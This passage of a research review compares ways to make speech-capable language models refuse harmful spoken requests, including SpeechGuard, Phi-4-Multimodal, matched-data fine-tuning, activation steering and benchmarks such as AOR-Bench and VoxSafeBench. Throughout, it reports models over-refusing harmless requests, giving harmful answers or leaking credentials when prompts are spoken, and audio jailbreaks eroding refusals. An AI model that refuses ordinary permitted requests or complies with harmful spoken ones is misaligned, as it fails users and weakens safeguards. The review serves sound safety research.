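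The rise from 63.9% to 81.4% does not show that spoken refusals are better training data than written ones, because the text-tuned model answered written questions and the speech model answered spoken ones. A fair comparison would have needed a speech model trained on written refusals and tested on the same recordings. Flan-T5 does not show the same advantage either. It gave 97.8% safe answers after text training and 97.5% after the full speech training, again on written and spoken questions respectively.

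The further rise from 81.4% to 84.2% is too small to interpret. The two recordings of each question have the same wording, so the test has closer to 180 independent items than 360. With that many items, the margin of error on a score near 80% is about six points either way.

The effect of the recognition stage is much clearer. Without it, the speech model built on Mistral answered 63.1% of harmful questions safely instead of 81.4%, and its helpfulness fell from 79% to 55%. Safety fell even though poor recognition can make a model look safe by accident, so spoken refusals seem to depend on the model first learning to understand speech. Without that stage, the model may have caught the topic of a question but missed the words that made it harmful. In one of the paper's sample answers, a question about making an improvised firearm from household items got the advice to gather a firearm, ammunition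 and a target.

Accidental safety was a larger problem in SpeechGPT, a public speech model tested for comparison. On the recordings, 61.3% of its answers were safe, but only 43.9% were both safe and relevant. For the main speech model on Mistral, the two figures differed by only 0.3 points, so nearly all its refusals addressed the actual question. Although the models refused plain requests, they were not secure against deliberate attacks on the audio.

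### What harmless speech did to safety

Amazon's team also trained its models without the spoken Alpaca instructions. The table compares these versions with the full models.

| Backbone | Helpful, without Alpaca | Helpful, with Alpaca | Safe, without Alpaca | Safe, with Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-XL | 24% | 42% | 92.2% | 97.5% |
| Mistral | 68% | 79% | 72.5% | 81.4% |
| Text-tuned Mistral | 54% | 81% | 91.9% | 84.2% |

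Training on harmless speech made all three models more helpful. It also made the models on Flan-T5 and the original Mistral safer, but the model on text-tuned Mistral became less safe. That model gave 27 more helpful answers to 100 harmless questions and about 14 more unsafe answers to 180 harmful ones. *SpeechGuard* describes a "healthy tension" between helpfulness and harmlessness in this case, but such a tension does not explain why the other two models improved on both measures.

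The backbones' starting points may explain it. Text-tuned Mistral had already learned from the written data to refuse. Without Alpaca, the second stage of speech training gave it only more safety data, which probably made it too cautious. Its backbone had answered 88% of the harmless questions helpfully in text, but the speech model answered only 54% helpfully. Adding Alpaca lowered the share of refusals in training ($q$ in the formula above) and made the model more likely to answer requests, including some it should have refused.

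The other two backbones refused almost nothing to begin with, so excess caution was less of a risk. Alpaca may have helped them mainly by giving them practice in following spoken instructions, which could have made it easier for them to apply the refusals learned from Moss to unfamiliar questions. Better speech recognition probably explains little of the gain, since over 98% of their answers to harmful questions were relevant even without Alpaca. Removing Alpaca also made the training set smaller, so the amount of training could explain part of the difference. The experiment does not separate these explanations. If the test is treated as 180 questions, each change in safety is only about twice its standard error, so the pattern needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

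The helpfulness score is also a loose measure of over-refusal, because an unhelpful answer may be a refusal, a misunderstanding or simply a bad answer. The speech model on text-tuned Mistral did sometimes refuse for no good reason. When asked for hidden beaches in South Florida, it replied that as an AI language model it could not recommend any. But most of the 100 harmless questions were ordinary requests, such as for code, mathematics or rewriting, rather than questions that resemble harmful ones, and all used the synthetic voice from training. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how the model would treat a harmless question that sounds harmful when a real user asks it.

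### Microsoft's Phi-4-Multimodal

Phi-4-Multimodal, released in 2025, is a better example of using spoken safety data in a model whose backbone already refused harmful requests. Microsoft converted its text safety datasets to speech with TTS software and included them in the second stage of speech training, which followed the speech recognition stage. The technical report does not give the size of the safety data, but its share was probably small, because the other data adds up to about 100 million examples, roughly the total for that stage.

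Microsoft measured how often the model produced harmful content in four categories. The table gives the harmful-answer rates for written and spoken prompts.

| Category | Written | Spoken |
|---|---|---|
| Violence | 7% | 4% |
| Sexual content | 6% | 4% |
| Self-harm | 0% | 1% |
| Hateful content | 3% | 4% |
| Average | 4% | 3.25% |

GPT-4o, a much larger model, averaged 1% on spoken prompts. Phi-4-Multimodal's similar rates for speech and text suggest that, after this training, a model can refuse spoken requests about as well as written ones. They do not show that speech is safer, because the report does not establish that the two tests used the same requests, and misheard prompts could have lowered the spoken rate.

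The published rates also don't show how much the spoken safety data contributed, because Microsoft published no version of the model trained without it. Given these rates, the frozen backbone might have carried many refusals over to speech by itself, in which case the extra data mattered little. Speech training might instead have badly weakened the refusals, and the data might have repaired most of the damage.

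The results for written prompts show a possible drawback. On XSTest, the test of harmless requests that look harmful, Phi-4-Multimodal refused 26.4% of the harmless prompts, compared with 20.8% for Phi-4-Mini. It also refused slightly fewer of the harmful ones, 92% compared with 93.5%. It is doubtful that additional safety data caused the over-refusal, because training a speech adapter with a frozen backbone should not have changed the answers to written prompts. The report does not explain the difference, and it gives no over-refusal rate for speech, where spoken safety data would be expected to have its effect.

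Microsoft acknowledges that the data contained only voices and did not include jailbreaks specific to audio. The lack of other sounds could matter in ordinary use, because silence or noise alone changed how some models answered in the tests by Savoldi and colleagues.

Converting written requests to speech also leaves out requests that are harmful only because a voice is present. Microsoft tested one such case by asking Phi-4-Multimodal to infer a speaker's race, religion, medical conditions or other sensitive attributes from recordings whose words gave no clue, such as a statement that fire is hot. The model made the inference for 27% of these prompts, compared with 49% for Qwen2-Audio. Adding a system prompt reduced Phi-4-Multimodal's rate to 0.4%. A written instruction was therefore enough to fix most of this problem, although developers could also record such requests and pair them with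 refusals.

The model's results were worse in outside tests. In RedVox, 16.1% of its answers were unsafe and another 16.8% were controversial. When the harmful part of the request was spoken, 44% of answers were unsafe or controversial. The unsafe share was 12% in English and 26% in Spanish, even though Microsoft had translated its text safety data into Spanish. These figures are not directly comparable with Microsoft's 3.25%, because RedVox uses human voices and nearly a third of its requests concern stereotypes, which often drew controversial answers from all the models.

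Its format may also contribute to the difference. Microsoft's general spoken questions put the entire request in the audio and left the written prompt empty. If the safety examples followed that format, training included few examples of RedVox's combination of harmful speech and a typed follow-up. If training data should match the input, it would also have to cover this combination and written requests accompanied by unrelated sound.

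Aloufi and colleagues found that Phi-4-Multimodal's answers tended to be somewhat more toxic when the prompt was spoken, whereas Qwen2-Audio's were more toxic when it was written. Phi-4-Multimodal also refused more often overall. Spoken safety data may have contributed, but the two models differ in their backbones and in nearly everything else about their training.

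## The case against refusal fine-tuning: harmless questions refused, and the alternatives

Text replay and spoken safety data both train a model to produce refusals. Critics object that most refusals look alike whatever the request, so a model can lower its training loss by linking them to words that often appear in harmful requests, without learning what makes those requests harmful. It will then refuse harmless questions that contain the same words. To make a model refuse harmful requests, the critics would instead change its internal activations, either through a different kind of training or while the model is running.

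### How harmless words come to trigger refusals

The most detailed account of why refusal fine-tuning makes models refuse harmless questions concerns text models. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request to help make a fake testimonial video, with actors posing as real customers. Only the deception is harmful, but training pairs the whole request with a refusal, so the model may also learn to associate refusing with "Can you help me" and "create a video". Xue and colleagues call these harmless cues refusal triggers.

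To test the idea, they had GPT-4o remove the harmful intent from training requests but keep everything else. A request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening the cabinet legally. An "uncensored" Llama 3 refused 3.6% of these harmless versions before refusal training and 71.4% afterwards, even though harmless examples had a weight of 0.8 in the loss and harmful ones only 0.2. When GPT-4o rewrote the harmless versions to share less with the originals, the rate fell to 45.4%. That drop supports the theory, but 45.4% is still so high that the model must also have become more cautious in general.

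Other work on text models supports the same conclusion. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) found that safety data is more repetitive than general instruction data, with two-word sequences scoring 0.048 for diversity compared with 0.205. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) found that the refusal statement itself encourages reliance on superficial cues, so a model may treat a question about where to shoot a good photo like one about shooting a person. Training only on the reasons for refusing reduced false refusals and kept safety at a comparable level. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) reports that during safety training, the probabilities of refusing truly toxic prompts and prompts that only seem toxic rise and fall together.

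If harmless cues trigger the unwanted refusals, training could pair those cues with helpful answers. Xue and colleagues compared two sets of harmless examples, about 22,000 general instructions from Alpaca and 248 examples built from the refusal triggers. They used each set alongside the same harmful requests and refusals. The table gives results for the uncensored Llama 3.

| Test | Before training | With 22,000 general examples | With 248 matched examples |
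|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests answered, SORRY-Bench | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |
| Ordinary chat requests refused, Koala | 5.0% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
| Harmless requests refused, JailbreakBench | 10.0% | 96.0% | 56.0% |
| School mathematics problems refused, GSM8K | 0.0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| Harmless requests refused, OR-Bench-Hard | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |

The matched examples led to much less over-refusal with about a ninetieth of the data, though the model still refused more than half of the harder harmless requests. The comparison may overstate their advantage. The model trained with the general examples refused nearly every school mathematics problem, which is odd after thousands of ordinary instructions with helpful answers, so those examples may have had unusually little influence in that run. A keyword matcher scored all the answers, so the rates are only approximate.

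### Four kinds of fine-tuning on three speech models

The main evidence from speech comes from Yang, Qu and colleagues at Monash University (2025). In *Reshaping Representation Space to Balance the Safety and Over-rejection*, they fine-tuned three generations of Alibaba's speech models after the models had been adapted to speech. Qwen-Audio had little safety training to begin with, Qwen2-Audio had a moderate amount, and Qwen2.5-Omni was the safest when harmful speech came with a written instruction.

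The team built three datasets of 1,400 spoken questions each. Most of the text came from BeaverTails, a collection of questions and answers covering 14 categories of harm. Google's text-to-speech software read the questions aloud in randomly chosen American English voices.

- Basic contains harmful and harmless questions, each with a complete safe answer.
- Mirror contains 700 harmful questions, 50 from each category, and 700 matched harmless questions. GPT-4 Turbo made each match by changing one to three words. "How do I teach my dog to kill cats?" became a question about teaching the dog to befriend cats.
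- Parallel keeps the 700 harmful questions from Mirror but replaces the matches with unrelated harmless questions, such as one about the meaning of "hot cold cognition".

Comparing Mirror with Parallel isolates the effect of matching, because the harmful half is identical. The team then tried four forms of supervised fine-tuning.

| Variant | Dataset | Target for a harmful question | Target for a harmless question |
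|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | Basic | a complete safe answer | a complete answer |
| First word, matched | Mirror | "I", as in "I'm sorry" | the first word of the model's original answer |
| First word, unrelated | Parallel | "I" | the first word of the model's original answer |
| Deep | Mirror | up to ten tokens of a harmful answer, then a refusal | a complete answer |

These models usually start refusals with "I" and helpful answers with words such as "The" or "Sure". The first-word variants rely on this difference, because if training makes "I" more likely as the first word, the rest of the refusal tends to follow. The deep variant instead prepares the model to stop and refuse after it has begun to comply.

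All four variants kept the audio encoder frozen and used low-rank adapters to change the backbone. The team paired each recording with a short written instruction, such as one to answer the question in the audio. Training made ten passes through the data and took about 35 minutes on two graphics cards. The models answered every test question five times. The first three columns of results below show harmful-answer rates. Qwen-Audio has no audio-only rate because it does not accept audio-only input.

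| Model | Training | Audio with instruction | Text only | Audio only | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Audio | none | 56.65% | 19.49% | – | 1.14% |
| Qwen-Audio | full answer | 24.86% | 36.29% | – | 0.40% |
| Qwen-Audio | first word, matched | 7.60% | 3.77% | – | 7.83% |
| Qwen-Audio | first word, unrelated | 2.11% | 1.77% | – | 18.06% |
| Qwen-Audio | deep | 0.34% | 1.26% | – | 85.49% |
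| Qwen2-Audio | none | 28.11% | 10.93% | 6.17% | 1.31% |
| Qwen2-Audio | full answer | 19.66% | 36.11% | 19.83% | 0.74% |
| Qwen2-Audio | first word, matched | 2.63% | 1.43% | 1.31% | 10.11% |
| Qwen2-Audio | first word, unrelated | 1.94% | 1.03% | 0.86% | 16.63% |
| Qwen2-Audio | deep | 2.51% | 1.31% | 1.43% | 16.69% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | none | 10.00% | 13.09% | 8.63% | 1.66% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | full answer | 34.00% | 24.00% | 12.74% | 0.29% |
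| Qwen2.5-Omni | first word, matched | 2.23% | 2.57% | 1.54% | 6.17% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | first word, unrelated | 0.80% | 1.66% | 1.09% | 8.00% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | deep | 1.94% | 2.97% | 2.46% | 34.23% |

Full-answer tuning is the closest of the four to ordinary training on spoken safety data, and it mostly made the models less safe. Qwen2-Audio's harmful-answer rate rose from 6.17% to 19.83% for audio alone and from 10.93% to 36.11% for text. Over-refusal fell in all three models, so they had become more willing to answer everything. This weakens the case that a small set of spoken safety examples can restore refusals, but critics usually describe the opposite failure, in which models refuse harmless questions.

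Yang and colleagues blame the lack of safety data designed for speech models, since text collections do not cover every combination of inputs. The answers in Basic may also have contributed, because safe answers to harmful questions are not always refusals, and training on answers that engage with the question might have encouraged the models to comply. However, Amazon's *SpeechGuard* models became much safer after training on complete answers, though they used far more examples.

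The first-word variants made the models safer but increased over-refusal. Training with matched questions rather than unrelated ones lowered over-refusal by an average of 6.2 points across the three models. Qwen2-Audio, for example, refused 10.11% of harmless test questions after training with matched questions and 16.63% after training with unrelated ones. Matching also made harmful answers somewhat more frequent, by less than one point on Qwen2-Audio and up to 5.5 points on Qwen-Audio when an instruction came with the audio.

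Matched questions do not always prevent over-refusal. The deep variant used the same matched data, yet Qwen-Audio refused 85.49% of harmless questions. Qwen2-Audio refused only 16.69%, so the extent of over-refusal depends heavily on the model.

An important comparison is missing because no variant was trained on ordinary, complete refusals alongside matched harmless questions and their answers. Full-answer tuning used different questions and targets from the first-word variants, and the deep variant added the start of a harmful answer. It is therefore unclear how well standard refusals combined with good harmless data would have worked.

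### Weighing harmful answers against needless refusals

To rank the methods, Yang and colleagues subtract the increase in over-refusal from the decrease in harmful answers and call the result net safety improvement. If $A_0$ and $A$ are the harmful-answer rates before and after training, and $R_0$ and $R$ the over-refusal rates, the score is

$$\text{NSI} = (A_0 - A) - (R - R_0)$$

For Qwen2-Audio with matched first-word training, given audio and an instruction, this is

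$$(28.11 - 2.63) - (10.11 - 1.31) = 25.48 - 8.80 = 16.68$$

The score is useful because it gives no credit to a model that simply refuses everything. But it treats a one-point change in either rate as equally important, and few developers would choose that weighting if they thought about who uses the model. Let $h$ be the share of requests that are harmful, $C_A$ the cost of one harmful answer and $C_R$ the cost of one needless refusal. The average benefit per request is then

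$$h\,C_A\,(A_0-A) - (1-h)\,C_R\,(R-R_0)$$

If 1% of requests are harmful, equal weighting amounts to assuming that a harmful answer is 99 times as bad as a needless refusal. In the example above, training is worthwhile if a harmful answer is more than about 34 times as bad. For audio alone, where the harmful-answer rate was only 6.17% before training, the threshold for the same training is about 180 times. These figures assume that all harmless requests resemble the test questions. Most real requests are probably further from anything harmful, which would make needless refusals rarer and lower the thresholds.

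A model that is already fairly safe also has little room to improve its score. With audio alone, Qwen2-Audio could gain at most 6.17 points, so a method that increased over-refusal by more than that would score below zero even if it eliminated harmful answers. Matched first-word training gave it a score of −3.94 in that mode.

### Moving harmful and harmless questions apart

Yang and colleagues propose adjusting the vector that the model computes in its last layer just before choosing the first word of its answer, instead of using written answers as training targets. In safer models, these vectors form separate clusters for harmful and harmless questions. In Qwen-Audio, they were mixed together. The method pushes the two groups apart and moves the harmful group to where the model tends to start its answer with "I".

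The model receives each of the 700 harmful spoken questions in Mirror with a written instruction to refuse, then the matched harmless questions without it. The average difference between the two sets of vectors gives a direction towards refusal, but some of that difference only reflects the changed words. The method therefore keeps the coordinates that most raise the score of "I" and sets the others to zero.

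For example, suppose the average difference has three coordinates, (0.4, −0.2, 0.3), and the model's weights for "I" are (0.5, 0.6, −0.1). Multiplying them coordinate by coordinate gives contributions of 0.20, −0.12 and −0.03. Only the first raises the score of "I", so the method keeps (0.4, 0, 0). Adding this vector raises the score by 0.20, and subtracting it lowers the score by the same amount.

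Write $s$ for the selected vector, $f_0(d)$ for the original model's vector for question $d$, and $f_\theta(d)$ for the vector in the model being trained. With $H$ for the harmful questions and $B$ for the harmless ones, the loss is

$$\sum_{d\in H}\lVert f_\theta(d)-(f_0(d)+s)\rVert^2+\sum_{d\in B}\lVert f_\theta(d)-(f_0(d)-s)\rVert^2+\lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert^2$$

The first term moves harmful questions towards refusal, the second moves harmless ones away from it, and the third penalises changes to the model's weights. The second term is needed because training that only pushed towards refusal could move harmless questions towards it too.

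| Model | Audio with instruction | Text only | Audio only | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Audio | 7.54% | 0.46% | – | 2.51% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 5.94% | 2.80% | 2.40% | 2.06% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 2.06% | 2.69% | 1.66% | 2.17% |

Over-refusal averaged only 0.88 points higher than in the original models. For Qwen-Audio and Qwen2.5-Omni, harmful-answer rates were as low, or nearly as low, as with matched first-word training, so the method was clearly better. On AIR-Bench, a test of audio chat scored out of 10, Qwen2.5-Omni and Qwen2-Audio lost less than 0.1 points, while Qwen-Audio fell from 6.03 to 5.43.

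The choice is less obvious for Qwen2-Audio. When an instruction came with the audio, the model gave harmful answers 3.31 points more often after the new method than after matched first-word training, but over-refused 8.05 points less often. A developer who weighted the two errors equally would prefer the new method, while one who weighted harmful answers more than about 2.4 times as heavily as over-refusal would prefer first-word training.

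Some of the low over-refusal also comes from tuning the method to each model. Qwen2-Audio's over-refusal was 2.06% when the method kept a quarter of the coordinates and 3.89% when it kept about half, the setting used for the other two models. The team chose a quarter after seeing these results, so the 2.06% may be slightly optimistic. The penalty on weight changes mattered more, since Qwen2-Audio's over-refusal reached 9.14% without it.

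The method is also closer to refusal training than its critics' framing suggests. It still fine-tunes the model on spoken harmful questions and still aims for an answer that begins with "I". It changes the target for each question, which is now a position relative to the original model's own vector.

### Steering the model while it runs

A second alternative, *SARSteer* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026), leaves the model's weights unchanged and adds a fixed vector to its internal activations each time it produces a token. The researchers calculated this vector from 100 harmful spoken questions and 100 matched harmless ones. A language model wrote the harmless versions, for example by changing a question about making a fake bank statement to one about getting an official statement. OpenAI's text-to-speech software converted both sets to audio.

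At each layer, the method first records the average activation for the harmful questions. It repeats the measurement after adding the sentence "I cannot assist with that." to the written instruction. The difference between the averages, $v$, points towards refusal. Adding it to every request would also affect harmless ones, so the method next finds the ten directions along which the activations for harmless questions vary most. If $U$ contains these directions as its columns, the final vector and the steered activation are

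$$v_\perp = v - UU^\top v, \qquad h' = h + 0.1\,v_\perp$$

If harmless questions varied mainly along the first of two axes and $v$ were (3, 4), the method would keep only (0, 4).

Steering reduced the harmful-answer rate on spoken test questions from 51.6% to 10.8% in Qwen2-Audio and from 15.6% to 10.0% in Kimi-Audio. Lin and colleagues also averaged the share of harmful questions refused and the share of matched harmless questions answered. This average rose from 70.2% to 80.0% in Qwen2-Audio and from 61.4% to 88.8% in Kimi-Audio. Like net safety improvement, it gives equal weight to both kinds of error. It also depends on a keyword matcher whose list includes phrases, such as "avoid" and "It's important to note", that can appear in helpful answers.

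Results on newer models are much weaker. The table compares steering to AdaShield, a written system prompt that tells the model to check the audio for harmful content. Each cell gives the harmful-answer rate, followed by the share of matched harmless questions refused.

| Model | No defence | SARSteer | AdaShield prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 42.0% / 0.0% | 31.2% / 0.8% | 25.2% / 54.4% |
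| Qwen3-Omni | 7.2% / 1.0% | 5.2% / 1.6% | 3.6% / 55.2% |
| Voxtral-Mini | 34.0% / 0.4% | 30.0% / 0.8% | 2.4% / 54.0% |

Steering caused almost no over-refusal here, but Qwen2.5-Omni and Voxtral still answered around 30% of the harmful questions. Steering alone would not be enough for a developer whose main concern is harmful answers.

Lin and colleagues also retrained Qwen2-Audio with the Monash method, using the same 100-sample set they had used for steering. The retrained model gave harmful answers to 52.4% of the test questions, no better than the 51.6% without any defence. On SORRY-Bench, the rate rose from 27.5% to 38.4% with retraining, whereas steering reduced it to 13.4%. Retraining took 1,145 seconds, and preparing the steering vector took 266. These results suggest that the Monash method needs more data than steering does, but they don't show that steering is better in general,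 because the original Monash experiments used 1,400 questions and Lin and colleagues did not test ordinary refusal fine-tuning.

### Over-refusal in models already in use

A developer could avoid both training and steering by adding a safety instruction. This worked well in the tests by Roh and colleagues, but the AdaShield results show that such an instruction can make a model refuse more than half of matched harmless questions. Feng, Li Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models*, found a similar problem across ten open speech models. Without added defences, the models refused an average of 17.1% of 100 harmless spoken requests. A separate input filter raised the rate to 30.7%, and a defensive prompt raised it to 46.1%.

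*AOR-Bench* tests a kind of over-refusal that only audio can produce. Its recordings combine speech that sounds harmful by itself with background noise that makes it harmless, such as the sounds of cooking, a game or an emergency response. The team at Pennsylvania State University took the background sound from AI-generated videos, had language models propose and screen the sentences, and added synthetic speech. The benchmark has 50 scenes with ten sentences each, and variations in voice, emotion and speed bring the total to 3,000 recordings. People who checked a sample judged 92.0% of the sentences harmful on their own and 95.3% of the full recordings harmless.

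All twelve models refused some of these recordings, at rates from 17.8% for Qwen2-Audio to 66.2% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, with an average of about 37%. Every model refused less often when it also received a written description of the background, so part of the problem is that the models make too little use of the audio. A safety prompt raised refusal rates, in some cases to 100%.

These rates are cause for concern about speech models in general, but they provide little evidence about whether refusal training caused the problem, because the benchmark compares finished models that differ in many ways and has no version of each without safety training. Some caution may also be reasonable in this test, since background noise is easy to fake and a model that dropped its refusals whenever it heard kitchen sounds would be easy to abuse.

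The same work tested two ways to reduce over-refusal. Asking the model to reason about the background and the request together lowered the rate from 43.0% to 18.0% in GPT-Audio, from 31.2% to 5.2% in Gemini 3 and from 43.2% to 20.6% in MiMo-V2-Omni. This comparison covers only the innocent recordings, so the same reasoning could also have made the models answer harmful requests more often. Simple steering away from refusal reduced over-refusal in three open models but also made them refuse fewer harmful requests, and their combined score fell. This would be expected if refusals of harmless and harmful requests share the same internal direction, and it explains why *SARSteer* is designed to remove the part of its vector that affects harmless questions.

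### What advocates of fine-tuning reply

Supporters of fine-tuning accept that it can cause over-refusal, but they attribute much of it to poor harmless data. The comparison of Mirror with Parallel supports this view, because changing only the harmless half of the training set reduced over-refusal in all three models. The work on refusal triggers also supports it, since 248 well-chosen examples reduced over-refusal more than thousands of general ones did. Matched harmless examples are also easy to make, because a language model can rewrite the harmful questions as harmless ones and the same text-to-speech software can read both versions.

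They can also object that Yang and colleagues' experiments were a harsh test. A developer who follows either remedy would mix refusals into a large body of spoken instructions, whereas the team trained for ten passes on 1,400 safety questions and nothing else. The first-word variants taught the model how to begin an answer to a harmful question but gave it no reasons, and Kim and Kim's results suggest that the reasons are more useful. *SpeechGuard* reports that adding harmless spoken instructions made all its models more helpful. However, Phi-4-Multimodal was trained on a large mix and still refused many harmless written prompts.

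Vision-language models can also refuse in one format and comply in another. Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, trained models to refuse harmful requests to locate a person or object in an image. When the training mix included harmless examples, over-refusal stayed at or below 5.3% on tests resembling the training data. Without them, one model refused every harmless location request in a test of social bias. Harmless examples also worked best in their own format. On a separate test that asked for written answers, over-refusal was 24.7% with the full training mix but 55.0% when all the safety examples, harmful and harmless, asked for locations. If speech behaves similarly, written harmless examples may not be enough to stop a model from refusing harmless spoken questions.

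Advocates add that the alternatives also need paired audio. The Monash method used the same 700 spoken pairs as matched first-word training. This argument is weaker against steering, because Lin and colleagues used 100 pairs and their results barely changed when they cut the number to ten. The practical drawbacks of steering are that it requires modifying activations every time the model answers and has only a modest effect on newer models.

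The two approaches can also be combined. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* adds a stage before ordinary safety training that teaches a text model to represent toxic prompts differently from harmless ones that only seem toxic, and reports less over-refusal with safety preserved. A speech developer could do the same with matched recordings of the two kinds of prompt, then train on spoken refusals. Developers might also reduce over-refusal through preference optimisation, without giving up fine-tuning.

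## Does refusal learned from text carry over to speech?

Advocates of text replay and advocates of spoken safety data disagree about whether a model that has learned to refuse a written request will also refuse it when spoken. If refusals carry over, harmful-answer rates for written and spoken requests should rise and fall together, and written safety examples should protect against spoken requests about as well as recordings would. If refusals depend on the input mode, a model could refuse a written request but answer the same request in speech, and more written examples would do little to close the gap.

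Most published tests compare refusals in text and speech in a finished model, after training that often included audio as well as text. These tests can show whether refusal rates differ between text and speech, but if the rates are the same, they can't show which part of the training was responsible.

### Scores for the same requests in writing and in speech

*VoxSafeBench* presents each harmful request as text, as clean synthetic speech, and as speech with varied voices and background sounds. It excludes any recording in which a speech recogniser got more than 5% of the words wrong. Without jailbreaks, the open models and GPT-4o-Audio all refused more than 91% of the harmful requests. Gemini 3 Pro refused more of the English requests in clean speech (92.1%) than in text (82.5%).

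The results were different for credentials. In this part of the benchmark, a user asks the model to repeat, format, check or save a credential, such as an account number or a software access key, and the model should not restate it. The table gives the share of requests in which the model leaked the credential.

| Model | Written | Clean speech | Varied speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 23.9% | 77.7% | 81.2% |
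| Gemini 3 Flash | 68.5% | 89.8% | 90.1% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 72.6% | 69.5% | 68.8% |
| Kimi-Audio | 66.8% | 62.9% | 65.2% |
| Mimo-Audio | 81.2% | 74.9% | 75.6% |

Gemini 3 Pro still refused harmful requests in speech but lost most of its protection of credentials, so developers can't assume that every kind of refusal will carry over just because one does. One possible reason for the loss is that a written key has a recognisable format, which disappears when someone reads it aloud. The open models leaked most credentials in writing too, so they had little protection to lose.

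Other tests find a larger gap even for ordinary harmful requests. Aloufi and colleagues found that safety fell by about 31% for Qwen2-Audio and 22% for Phi-4-Multimodal when the same requests were given as audio instead of text. They link the difference between the models to how each feeds audio into its backbone, but the models also have different backbones and training data, so the comparison can't isolate that cause. The gap Savoldi and colleagues found may be due to their requests, which combined speech with a typed question, whereas those in *VoxSafeBench* were entirely spoken.

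AI companies rarely publish matched scores. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) covers the voice models that replaced those behind ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode and reports large gains on difficult spoken prompts. For illicit behaviour, the main model's safety score rose from 0.74 to 0.97 on prompts from real users and from 0.63 to 0.97 on synthetic ones. For emotional reliance, it rose from 0.72 to 0.91 on synthetic prompts but fell from 0.88 to 0.82 on real ones, though this drop was not statistically significant. OpenAI takes the synthetic results to suggest that safety training transfers to clear, deliberately constructed risks, but warns that this may not hold for real conversations.

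These scores provide little evidence about transfer from text, because the card includes no scores on text prompts for comparison. The GPT-Live models can also delegate work to OpenAI's other models, whose refusals then count towards the result. And since OpenAI built the tests around the old models' weaknesses, any replacement was likely to score somewhat better.

For matched scores from OpenAI, the source is still OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024).

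| GPT-4o | Text | Audio |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that were not unsafe | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Harmless requests not refused | 0.81 | 0.82 |

OpenAI got the audio scores by converting its written safety tests to speech with text-to-speech software, playing them to the model, and running a text classifier on transcripts of the spoken answers. Harmful answers rose from 5% with text to 7% with audio. Over-refusal barely changed, so the model was not staying safe by refusing more spoken requests. OpenAI concluded that the safety training for text output had carried over to audio.

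The test does not fully support that conclusion. GPT-4o learned from text, images and audio in a single network, rather than having speech added to a text backbone later. Its post-training used a diverse set of input voices, and OpenAI does not say in the card how much of the safety data was spoken, so the good audio score could come from text training, audio training or both. The synthetic test voices also leave out much of what real users send. OpenAI acknowledges that intonation, background noise and cross-talk could change the model's behaviour, and reports anecdotal evidence that noise, echoes and poor recordings made it less safe.

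### Training on the same questions as text and as audio

Roh and colleagues came closer to testing causes by training models on either recordings or transcripts of the same harmless questions. The questions were factual, such as when the polio vaccine was developed, and native speakers from 11 English accent regions had recorded them. From about 6,000, the researchers took the quarter whose wording was closest to harmful requests. They froze the audio encoder and trained the backbone with low-rank adapters. They then played each model 520 harmful requests from the AdvBench benchmark in a synthetic voice and used a classifier to judge the answers.

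Training on recordings weakened refusals more than training on transcripts did in Audio Flamingo 3, but the opposite happened in Qwen2.5-Omni, although both models have the same type of backbone. Roh and colleagues attribute the difference to the connectors. In their account, the connector in Audio Flamingo 3 compresses sound into a region of the backbone's input space far from written language. Safety training on text barely covered that region, so training on recordings easily erodes refusals there. Qwen2.5-Omni passes its encoder's output on largely unchanged, which keeps speech and text close together, so training on either one disturbs the same refusals.

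If this is right, text replay should work well in models like Qwen2.5-Omni and poorly in models like Audio Flamingo 3. A gap that keeps text training from weakening spoken refusals should also keep written safety examples from strengthening them. But Audio Flamingo 3 became safer on spoken requests after training on transcripts, which the proposed gap does not explain.

The contrast between the models has other possible explanations. The learning rate for Qwen2.5-Omni was five times as high, which could be why even text did so much damage. Its connector may also do more than the account assumes, since Foo and Lee identified and tested a projector in the same model.

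The effects were also unstable. When the researchers used three quarters of the questions instead of one quarter, the harmful-answer rate after training on recordings fell from 9.42% to 2.69% in Qwen2.5-Omni but rose from 20.19% to 32.12% in Audio Flamingo 3. In Kimi-Audio, adding café noise to the training recordings cut the rate from 87.12% to 0.96%. Because all the training questions were harmless, the experiment measures only how refusals fade.

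### Recognising harm without refusing

Roh and colleagues also argue that the damaged models still recognise harmful requests and have only stopped refusing them. To look for the lost refusals, they compared the backbone's activations on requests that the original model had refused ($\mathcal{R}$) and on those it had answered ($\mathcal{C}$). With $\mu$ for the average activation of each group at a given layer, the direction associated with refusal is

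$$\hat r = \frac{\mu_{\mathcal{R}}-\mu_{\mathcal{C}}}{\lVert \mu_{\mathcal{R}}-\mu_{\mathcal{C}}\rVert}$$

They then measured how far the activations for all 520 requests pointed along $\hat r$ after training. In Audio Flamingo 3, the average near the end of the backbone fell from about 186 to 34 after training on recordings but stayed near its original level after training on transcripts. This matches the change in the model's answers.

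The evidence from Qwen2.5-Omni is weaker. The average fell from about 310 to 37 after training on recordings and to 42 after training on transcripts. The loss was therefore slightly smaller after text training, although Roh and colleagues describe it as deeper and text training led to more harmful answers. The original model also answered only one of the 520 requests, so $\mu_{\mathcal{C}}$ is the activation for a single request, and the direction may partly reflect that request's peculiarities.

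Both measurements are only indirect evidence that the models still recognise harm. The frozen encoder shows only that the backbone receives the same audio vectors as before. Roh and colleagues found better evidence when they tested two defences. One of them, a system prompt, restored refusals in a badly damaged version of each model. Harmful answers fell from 65.58% to zero in Kimi-Audio, from 24.42% to zero in Audio Flamingo 3 and from 30.09% to 0.58% in Qwen2.5-Omni.

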